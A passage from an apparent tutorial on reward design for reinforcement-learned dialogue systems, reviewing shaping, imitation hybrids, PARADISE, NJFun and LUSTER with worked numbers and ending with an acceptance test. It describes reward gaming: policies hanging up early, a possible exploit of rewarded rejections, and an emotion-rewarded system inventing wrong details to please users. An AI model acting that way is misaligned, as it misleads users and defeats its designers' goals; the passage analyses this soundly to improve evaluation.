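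The cancellation depends on setting the potential to zero at the end of every call. In the example, if a programmer leaves it at 6, the system earns nearly 6 points for ending a call with a full form, even if it never presented a flight.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, any other kind of extra reward may change the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Knowledge of the task can justify the penalty for confirming an empty slot, for example. The penalty isn't a difference of potentials, but it is harmless if the optimal policy never confirms an empty slot.

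### Faster training, same destination

Shaping can help a system that is stuck hanging up. If a good policy would score 14 from the start of the call and 15 after its first question, those scores can serve as potentials, with no discounting. Hanging up at once then scores −1 − 14 = −15, and asking the first question scores −1 + 15 − 14 = 0. The system can now learn that asking is better from a single turn, whereas before it had to complete a whole booking. Over the whole call, the good policy still beats hanging up at once by 15 points, as it did without shaping.

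Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping that starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. With simple Q-learning, the designer could therefore leave the reward unchanged and start the estimates in each state at the potential Φ(s) instead of zero.

For the same reason, shaping can't repair a reward whose best policy is bad. In the day-and-month form with a penalty of 5 per action, submitting an empty form would remain the best policy whatever potential the designer chose. Shaping also can't help if the success test accepts flights from the wrong city, or if the simulated callers answer six questions at once. In these cases, good shaping would only make the system learn the unwanted policy sooner.

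The designer also has to find a useful potential. Counting filled slots is easy but ignores whether the values are right. Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning*, trained a neural network and used its outputs as potentials. The network took the system's beliefs, the latest actions and the turn number, and produced a number for each turn. It was trained to make these numbers add up to the score of the whole dialogue. Unlike an earlier hand-written shaping method, it did not need the user's goal as an input, so it could also work with human users.

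Su and colleagues tested reward shaping on dialogues about Cambridge restaurants, with a success bonus of 20 and a turn penalty of 1. Over the first 1,000 simulated dialogues, policies learned fastest with the network's potentials, more slowly with hand-written ones, and slowest without shaping. In a second experiment, people recruited online talked to systems that started from random behaviour and trained for 400 dialogues. The policies with shaping again improved sooner, though the researchers averaged only three policies for each condition.

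These results are about how fast the systems learned. Su and colleagues don't report whether any system went through a stage of hanging up, so their experiments don't directly test that use of shaping. They also don't say what potential they assigned to a finished dialogue. If they used the network's last output instead of zero, the extra rewards would not have cancelled exactly.

### Starting from recorded behaviour

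A designer can avoid much of the early trial and error by first training the system to imitate recorded conversations. Like shaping, this affects only where learning starts, so the reward can still lead the system away from the behaviour it copied.

Reinforcement learning can make a dialogue system worse even when it starts from a good policy, as happened with the phone-number system of Zhang and colleagues. After imitation alone, the system succeeded in 75.7 per cent of simulated dialogues. Reinforcement learning raised this to 77.2 per cent when only the policy learned. When the component that records the caller's digits learned at the same time, success fell to 71.0 per cent, and successful dialogues shortened from 7.4 to 5.9 turns. They attribute the fall to the two components interfering with each other. Updating the components at different rates, and giving the digit-recording component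 easier examples first, raised success to 84.1 per cent.

### Staying close to it

Henderson, Lemon and Georgila (2008), in *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning of Dialogue Policies from Fixed Data Sets*, went further and kept the policy close to the recorded dialogues permanently. They trained it without a simulator, using 1,683 travel-booking dialogues between people and eight different systems. The systems chose among 74 actions, and the state was so detailed that 61 per cent of system turns began from a state that occurred only once.

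Plain reinforcement learning did very badly on these data. The policy tended to choose end-of-call actions even at the beginning of a call, and kept requesting information the caller had already given. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the recorded systems took end-of-call actions only in fairly successful dialogues, so those actions looked valuable at any point in a call. The problem was in the data, which had no examples of a system saying goodbye at the start of a call. Changing the reward weights would not have supplied them.

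Their solution ranks actions by

P(a | s) × [Q(s, a) − u]

where P(a | s) is the estimated probability that one of the recorded systems would take action a in state s, Q(s, a) is the estimated return, and u is the score they assume for situations unlike any in the recordings. Suppose that at the start of a call Q is 150 for a goodbye and 130 for asking about the departure city, and u is 100. If the recorded systems said goodbye at that point once in 1,000 calls and asked about the city in half of them, the goodbye scores 0.05 and the question 15. Lowering u brings the policy closer to pure imitation.

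They tested the policies on simulated callers, using the test reward described earlier, which gives half its points for confirmed slots. The last row is an average over the recorded dialogues, each cut off after the first flight offer.

| Policy | Total score | Score without confirmation points | System actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 34.9 | 25.6 | 31.3 |
| Imitation alone | 138.3 | 69.2 | 20.0 |
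| Hybrid | 140.3 | 70.3 | 17.7 |
| The eight recorded systems | 127.1 | 63.2 | 21.3 |

Imitation accounts for nearly all of the repair. It scores 103 points more than reinforcement learning alone, and the hybrid adds only 2 more, although that gain was statistically significant. Calls in the first row lasted 31 system actions on average, so choosing end-of-call actions early did not necessarily end the call.

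In early tests, the hybrid had the opposite fault and never ended a call. The recordings used one label for both "hello" and "goodbye", and the policy had learned to associate it with the start of a call. Henderson and colleagues added a rule that ended the call after the first flight offer and one reply. Because this rule ended the calls, the experiment can't show whether a system that stays close to the recordings learns when to end them.

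Choosing u requires care for the same reason. The best version set u 10 points below the estimated return for ending the call immediately. By the formula, ending the call always gets a positive score, and any action whose estimated return is more than 10 points below that of ending the call gets a negative one. If the estimate for ending is badly inflated, the system will hang up no matter how rarely the recorded systems did. A fixed u avoids this problem but did slightly worse in the tests.

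A permanent pull towards recorded behaviour, unlike a good starting point, can restrain a policy even when the reward favours worse behaviour. It needs reasonably good recorded conversations, and it carries over any faults that most of the recorded systems shared. It also discourages strategies that none of them tried, as a mask does, though less abruptly. The best hybrid policies still departed from pure imitation in about one action in four.

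Lemon, Georgila and Henderson (2006) moved the hybrid policy to a tourist information system and compared it with a hand-written policy in 180 dialogues with 18 people (*Evaluating Effectiveness and Portability of Reinforcement Learned Dialogue Strategies with Real Users*). Users believed they had completed the task in 81.8 per cent of dialogues with the hybrid policy and 67.6 per cent with the hand-written one. Since neither policy was pure imitation, the trial doesn't show how much the reinforcement learning contributed.

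## Fitting the reward to users and testing the policy with people

Instead of choosing round numbers for the reward, a designer can ask callers to rate their calls and use the ratings to estimate how much a success or an extra turn matters to them. This partly answers Paek's complaint that designers set rewards by intuition. The estimate can still be wrong, so the designer also has to test the finished policy with people.

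### Estimating the weights from ratings

The best-known method, PARADISE, dates from 1997. Walker (2000) sets out its assumptions in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*. A dialogue system's main aim is to satisfy its users, and their satisfaction depends on whether they complete the task and on factors such as the time and turns it takes and irritations like having to repeat an answer.

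The designer collects some calls, measures success and the costs in each, and asks every caller to fill in a questionnaire. A linear regression then finds the weights that bring the formula

satisfaction ≈ αN(success) − w₁N(cost₁) − w₂N(cost₂) − …

as close as possible to the ratings. N(x) means that the designer subtracts the average of x and divides by its standard deviation. This makes the weights comparable even though one cost is in seconds and another in turns.

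For the same reason, the weights can't go straight into a reward. Suppose that α is 0.4 and the weight on the number of turns is 0.2. If 80 per cent of calls succeed, the standard deviation of success (counted as 1 or 0) is 0.4. If call length has a standard deviation of 5 turns, the ratio of success bonus to turn penalty is

S/c = (0.4/0.4) / (0.2/5) = 25

A programmer who skipped the conversion and used 0.4 and 0.2 as S and c would get a ratio of 2. Hanging up on the first turn would then score higher than any booking that took more than three turns.

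### An email system trained on satisfaction

Walker applied PARADISE to ELVIS, a system that let people listen to their email by phone. ELVIS could ask the caller one question at a time or let her say what she wanted. When several messages matched her request, it could just list them, or it could also tell her what to say next or start reading the first. It could summarise a folder in three ways. These choices give more than a million possible policies, even with only 18 states.

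In the training calls, ELVIS chose at random and then kept to the same style for the rest of the call. Seventy-three people made three calls each. After every call they reported whether they had completed the task and answered nine questions on matters such as ease, pace and whether they would use the system regularly. The regression gave

satisfaction ≈ 0.27 × completion + 0.54 × recognition − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections

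with every measure normalised. Recognition is a score for how much the system understood, and a rejection is a reply such as "I'm sorry, I didn't understand you". The formula explained 39 per cent of the variation in satisfaction, and it predicted calls left out of the fitting about equally well.

Walker scored every training call with this formula, used the score as the reward at the end of the call, and calculated the best policy from the recorded calls without a simulator. The learned policy leads the caller and starts reading the first message. Six new people then made 18 calls with it. (For the summaries she tested a simpler version of the learned policy, because the original relied on knowing how far the caller had got with the experimental task.)

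The last row of the table is calculated from the others, with S = 20 and c = 1.

| | Training, caller leads | Training, system leads | Test of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported completion | 80% | 87% | 94% |
| System turns | 21.2 | 24.2 | 29.2 |
| Recognition score | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Satisfaction | 25.0 | 28.9 | 31.7 |
| Standard reward | −5.2 | −6.8 | −10.4 |

The fitted formula has no penalty for length, and the test calls were longer than the training calls. Callers were still more satisfied, and the difference from the training average of 27.5 was just significant (p = 0.047). The standard reward ranks the three columns in the opposite order to the callers' ratings, so the style they liked least would have scored best. A designer might reasonably double the bonus to 40 because each call contained two tasks, but the order would stay the same. It matches the callers'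 ratings only when S/c is above about 71.

The trial is weaker evidence that the fitted reward caused the improvement. Compared with the training average, completion rose from 85 to 94 per cent, but recognition fell slightly, interruptions increased and rejections stayed the same. From these changes, the fitted formula predicts that satisfaction would rise by at most 0.07 standard deviations. It rose by 4.2 points on a scale from 8 to 40, which is many times more. The trial had only six callers, and they may have rated the system more generously than the original 73 did.

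### Objections to a linear satisfaction model

Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, point out that PARADISE models often fit their data poorly, and that it is unclear how well they carry over to other systems and user groups. Walker notes that her callers were all new to ELVIS. Daily users of an email system may come to want something different, which would make the weights out of date.

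A regression also picks out factors that correlate with satisfaction, whether or not they cause it. In the training calls, dissatisfied callers interrupted more. In the test, callers interrupted 7.8 times per call, compared with 3.7 in training, yet they were happier. This is probably because the learned policy reads messages aloud without asking, so callers interrupt to skip the ones they don't want. Under the new policy, interruptions were no longer a sign of annoyance, but the reward still penalized them.

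The positive weight on rejections is even riskier. It probably arose because the recognition score already penalizes rejections, and the extra term offsets part of that penalty. ELVIS couldn't exploit it because a fixed rule determined when to reject an answer. But a policy that could choose when to say "I didn't understand you" would earn reward for rejecting answers it had understood, unless the recognition score fell enough to cancel the gain.

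A linear formula can't represent a preference for a middle value either. Callers may dislike both a list of one flight and a list of forty, but a single weight on list length can only favour the shortest or the longest. The regression also can't estimate a weight for something that hardly varies. If nearly every caller in the sample gets the right ticket, success will seem not to matter, and a system trained on that formula won't be rewarded for booking the right flights.

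### A reward from conversations with a hidden operator

PARADISE needs ratings of a working system, and a designer starting on a new task doesn't have a system to rate. Rieser and Lemon avoided this problem with a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which a hidden person plays the system while users believe they are talking to a machine. Six operators helped 21 users find music while the users drove in a simulator. The operators could speak or show a list on a screen, and software deleted words from 40 per cent of the users' utterances to imitate recognition errors.

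The operators were not especially good at the job. They sometimes gave drivers very long lists, and their average ratings fell slightly with practice. These weaknesses are a reason to learn from the users' ratings instead of copying the operators.

From the ratings, Rieser and Lemon estimated how easy users found the task:

task ease = −20.2 × turns + 11.8 × completion + 8.7 × presentation

In their sample dialogues, full completion contributes 118 points, which offsets the penalty for only 5.8 turns, compared with 20 under the standard reward. A well-chosen list can offset roughly five more. To avoid the straight-line problem, they fitted a curve for the presentation score, which peaks at about 15 items on the screen. For items read aloud, they used a line that turns negative at four items.

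The formula explained only 14 per cent of the variation in the operators' data, so its typical error was about 7 per cent smaller than the error from always guessing the average rating.

The researchers trained a policy on one simulated user and tested it on another, then compared it with a policy that imitated the average operator. Seventeen people also tried both policies in 204 typed dialogues. Each pair of numbers gives the result for the imitation policy first, then the learned one.

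| | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 8.4, 5.9 | 5.9, 5.1 |
| Items on the screen | 61, 11 | 52, 9 |
| Average reward | −1,741, 44 | −628, 38 |

Rieser and Lemon describe this as 50 times more reward in simulation and almost 18 times more with people. Such ratios mean little when one number is negative, because adding a constant to every dialogue's score would change them. Most of the gap also comes from extrapolating the presentation curve far beyond the ratings it was fitted to. In one sample dialogue, an over-long list scores −2,151 for presentation, the same penalty as 900 extra turns. A user in the original experiment who saw 142 items had rated the presentation 1 out of 5.

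The ratings are better evidence. People rated the learned policy higher on all five questions, including task ease (5.51 against 4.78) and willingness to use the system in future (4.68 against 3.86). The average gain is 0.77 points, or 11 per cent of what appears to be a seven-point scale. This is close to the "on average 10%" that Rieser and Lemon report. Their conclusion also reports a 49 per cent gain in task ease, which doesn't match these figures.

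The trial compared learning with imitation, so it doesn't show that fitting the weights was better than guessing them. A hand-set reward with a penalty for long lists might have produced much the same policy. Because users typed, the trial also didn't test how well the policy works when there are speech recognition errors.

### Checking whether the fitted weights hold

Rieser and Lemon then refitted the formula using the ratings from the trial with people, which few designers do. The weights below are for the same two measures in each fit.

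| Source of the ratings | Presentation | Turns | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden operators | 0.09 | −0.20 | 12% |
| Imitation policy | 0.54 | −0.34 | 55% |
| Learned policy | 0.49 | −0.36 | 48% |

The percentages are corrected for the number of measures, which is why the first is 12 and not 14. All three formulas reward good presentation and penalise length. Completion dropped out of the last two because it hardly varied, as people finished almost every task.

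Rieser and Lemon call the reward "relatively stable", which is fair for the signs of the weights but not for their relative sizes. The weight on presentation is less than half the weight on turns in the operators' data, but about one and a half times the weight on turns in the trial. A policy trained on the later formulas would have more incentive to use a turn to produce a better list.

They also used the formula fitted to each policy's dialogues to predict the ratings of the other policy's dialogues. The typical error was 15 to 18 per cent of the scale, no worse than when they tested a formula on the system it came from. Guessing the average rating every time would have given errors of about 21 and 26 per cent. This is useful evidence that ratings of one system can help judge another. But they trained the policy with the formula from the operators' data, and they report no such test for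 that formula.

### Rewarding success alone

The reward for NJFun, the New Jersey leisure system, depends only on success, which avoids the problem of weights. In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2000), a preprint of their 2002 article, Singh, Litman and colleagues gave +1 if the system searched with exactly the activity, place and time of day in the caller's instructions, and −1 otherwise.

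NJFun's designers let it learn only where they thought experts could reasonably disagree. In 42 of its 62 states, it chose between an open and a more directed question, or between confirming a value and accepting it. In the rest, the action was fixed. The designers cite the behaviour in Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert's simulations as what they wanted to rule out, and NJFun had no option to say goodbye at the start of a call. It also asked for each item at most twice, which kept calls from running too long even without a turn penalty.

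These limits also made it possible to train with human callers. NJFun chose at random between two sensible options, so callers could complete their tasks while the program explored. Fifty-four AT&T employees made 311 training calls, and another 21 made 124 calls with the learned policy. That policy starts with an open question, becomes more directed if it has to ask again, and mostly confirms values with low recognition confidence.

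| Measure (range) | Training | Test | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact completion (−1 to 1) | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Partial completion (−1 to 3) | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.03 |
| Correct values (0 to 3) | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.04 |
| Overall verdict (−1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Easy to find the place (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| Knew what to say (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
| System understood me (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
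| Would use it regularly (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

Exact completion rose from 52 to 64 per cent of calls, an increase that narrowly missed significance at the usual 5 per cent level. The two related measures, which give credit for partly correct searches, improved significantly. None of the callers' ratings changed significantly. Singh and colleagues noticed that fewer callers gave very high or very low ratings, but had no firm explanation.

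The gain also depended on callers' experience with the system. Completion rose from 46 to 69 per cent on a caller's third to sixth tasks but fell from 66 to 55 per cent on the first two, although that drop was not significant. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so differences between the tasks may account for some of this. A service that most callers ring only once should still look at first calls separately before adopting such a policy.

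NJFun's results also show why a learned policy should be tested with new callers. Of the twelve training calls that happened to follow the learned policy throughout, ten succeeded. The model built from the training data predicted success in 77 per cent of calls, but the rate with new callers was 64 per cent. When a program picks the policy that looks best in a set of recordings, part of that policy's lead is usually luck. A simple rule that always asks open questions and always confirms also succeeded in 64 per cent of its training calls (7 of 11). Eleven calls are far too few to show that the two are equally good, but the trial with new callers didn't include the rule, so it doesn't show that the learned policy was better.

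### A better return with fewer successes

In *Dialogue Management for Interactive API Search*, Eberhart and McMillan (2021) ran a small trial in which programmers chatted with a search system to find functions in a software library. They compared a learned policy, which could suggest single functions or ask for more detail, with one that answered every query with a list of six functions. They scored dialogues by subtracting 1 per turn, a further 0.3 for a list the user hadn't asked for, and 0.5 for an unrequested page of documentation.

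| | Learned policy | List policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −12.01 | −16.69 |
| Success rate | 58% | 75% |

Each of the four programmers did six tasks with one of the policies, so the success rates correspond to 7 and 9 successes out of 12. A difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance. The trial is still a clear example of how return and success can diverge, because the cause is visible in the reward.

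During training, the system earned 10 points for a success and up to 5 for moving the right function up the results. The evaluation reward included neither term, so the system scores better when a programmer settles for the wrong function on turn 3 than when one finds the right function on turn 12. Eberhart and McMillan attribute the list policy's higher success rate to a kind of brute force, because it can show up to 150 functions in the 25 turns allowed. This takes time, but the right function is likely to be among them. Another possible reason, which they did not test, is that a single confident suggestion could persuade a programmer to accept a wrong answer, making the dialogue shorter but unsuccessful.

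Adding a success bonus S to the evaluation shows how much depends on the missing term. The list policy scores higher if

0.75S − 16.69 > 0.58S − 12.01

which, with the exact success rates, means S above about 28. With the usual bonus of 20 the learned policy would still score higher. With a bonus of 50, which the earlier rule of S = 2cL gives for a 25-turn limit, the list policy would win.

The simulator did not predict this. Its estimate of the learned policy's reward was quite good, at −13.3 compared with −12.0 for people. But with simulated programmers, the list policy ran out of turns without success more often than the learned policy did.

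### Adding the user's emotion to the reward

In more recent work, a program estimates satisfaction during the conversation, as with Ultes and Maier's interaction quality score. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* presents LUSTER, a system that builds on a language model and combines rewards for emotion and success.

The system generates several possible replies to the same message. A simulated user reacts to each one and labels its own emotion as positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). Each reply's reward is its emotion score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A polite reply to an already cheerful user therefore earns nothing extra if every alternative would have pleased her too. This limits the exploit described earlier, in which a system could collect points by prolonging a chat with a happy caller.

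The researchers trained versions with different rewards and ran 3,000 simulated dialogues with each. Every version in the table except the first also learned from examples to recognise emotions and choose a suitable tone.

| Version | Success rate (%) | Average emotion |
|---|---|---|
| No emotion labels, no reinforcement learning | 54.4 | 0.327 |
| No reinforcement learning | 54.7 | 0.342 |
| Reward for emotion only | 49.0 | 0.404 |
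| Reward for success only | 56.9 | 0.339 |
| Both rewards (LUSTER) | 58.0 | 0.352 |

With the emotion reward alone, simulated users were happiest but completed the fewest tasks. The system also omitted or invented more details, such as giving a wrong address, and the researchers suggest that it could still please the simulated user. This is a new kind of degenerate policy, in which the user leaves satisfied with a wrong or missing booking. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with another language model, the emotion reward raised the success rate from 47.5 to 49.8 per cent.

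The advantage of both rewards over success alone is 1.1 points, which is smaller than its standard error. The emotion reward may therefore have made users a little happier without reducing success, but the table doesn't show that it helped them complete their tasks.

In a trial with paid online workers, 90.9 per cent said that LUSTER had given them all the information they needed, compared with 87.8 per cent for the version in the table's first row. Their average mood afterwards was 4.22 out of 5 with LUSTER and 4.05 with the other version. With about 100 ratings for each system, the difference in success could easily be chance, and the researchers claim significance only against an older system. LUSTER asked clarifying questions in 73 per cent of the dialogues, up from 53 per cent, and some of them were unnecessary. People also wrote much shorter messages than the simulated user, so conversations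 like theirs had been rare in the policy's training.

### An acceptance test

Before replacing an old policy with a learned one, the designer can run the same four checks on both. She should write down the pass marks first, because it is easy to find a reason to accept a policy that took weeks to train.

She starts by reporting the success rate and the average dialogue length separately. If the new policy succeeds more often but takes more turns, she calculates the extra turns per additional success, and whoever runs the service can decide whether they are worth it. If the new policy produces shorter dialogues but succeeds less often, a higher average reward is no reason to accept it.

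Next, she runs both policies on a second simulator. It should differ from the training simulator in the caller behaviors that most affect the policy, such as how often callers correct a wrong city or volunteer several values at once. Rieser and Lemon's two simulators came from the same small set of recorded user turns, so both could easily be wrong about how people behave in the same way. If the new policy is better on one simulator and worse on the other, she needs recordings of people to find out which simulator is more realistic.

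She then reads transcripts. Faults are most likely in the shortest calls, the longest calls and the failures, but she should also read a random sample of calls recorded as successes. If she reads 50 random calls and finds no fault of a certain kind, that kind probably affects fewer than 6 per cent of calls.

Finally, she randomly assigns new callers to one of the two policies during the same period. This avoids the weakness of the ELVIS and NJFun trials, which compared one group of people with an earlier one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success from 52 to 64 per cent, she needs about 260 calls with each policy, and more if each person makes several calls. Every caller answers a few questions about ease, length and whether they would use the system again. If success rises and the ratings stay level, as with NJFun, she can accept the policy. If the ratings rise while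 success falls, she should reject it, because some of the satisfied callers have tickets from the wrong city.
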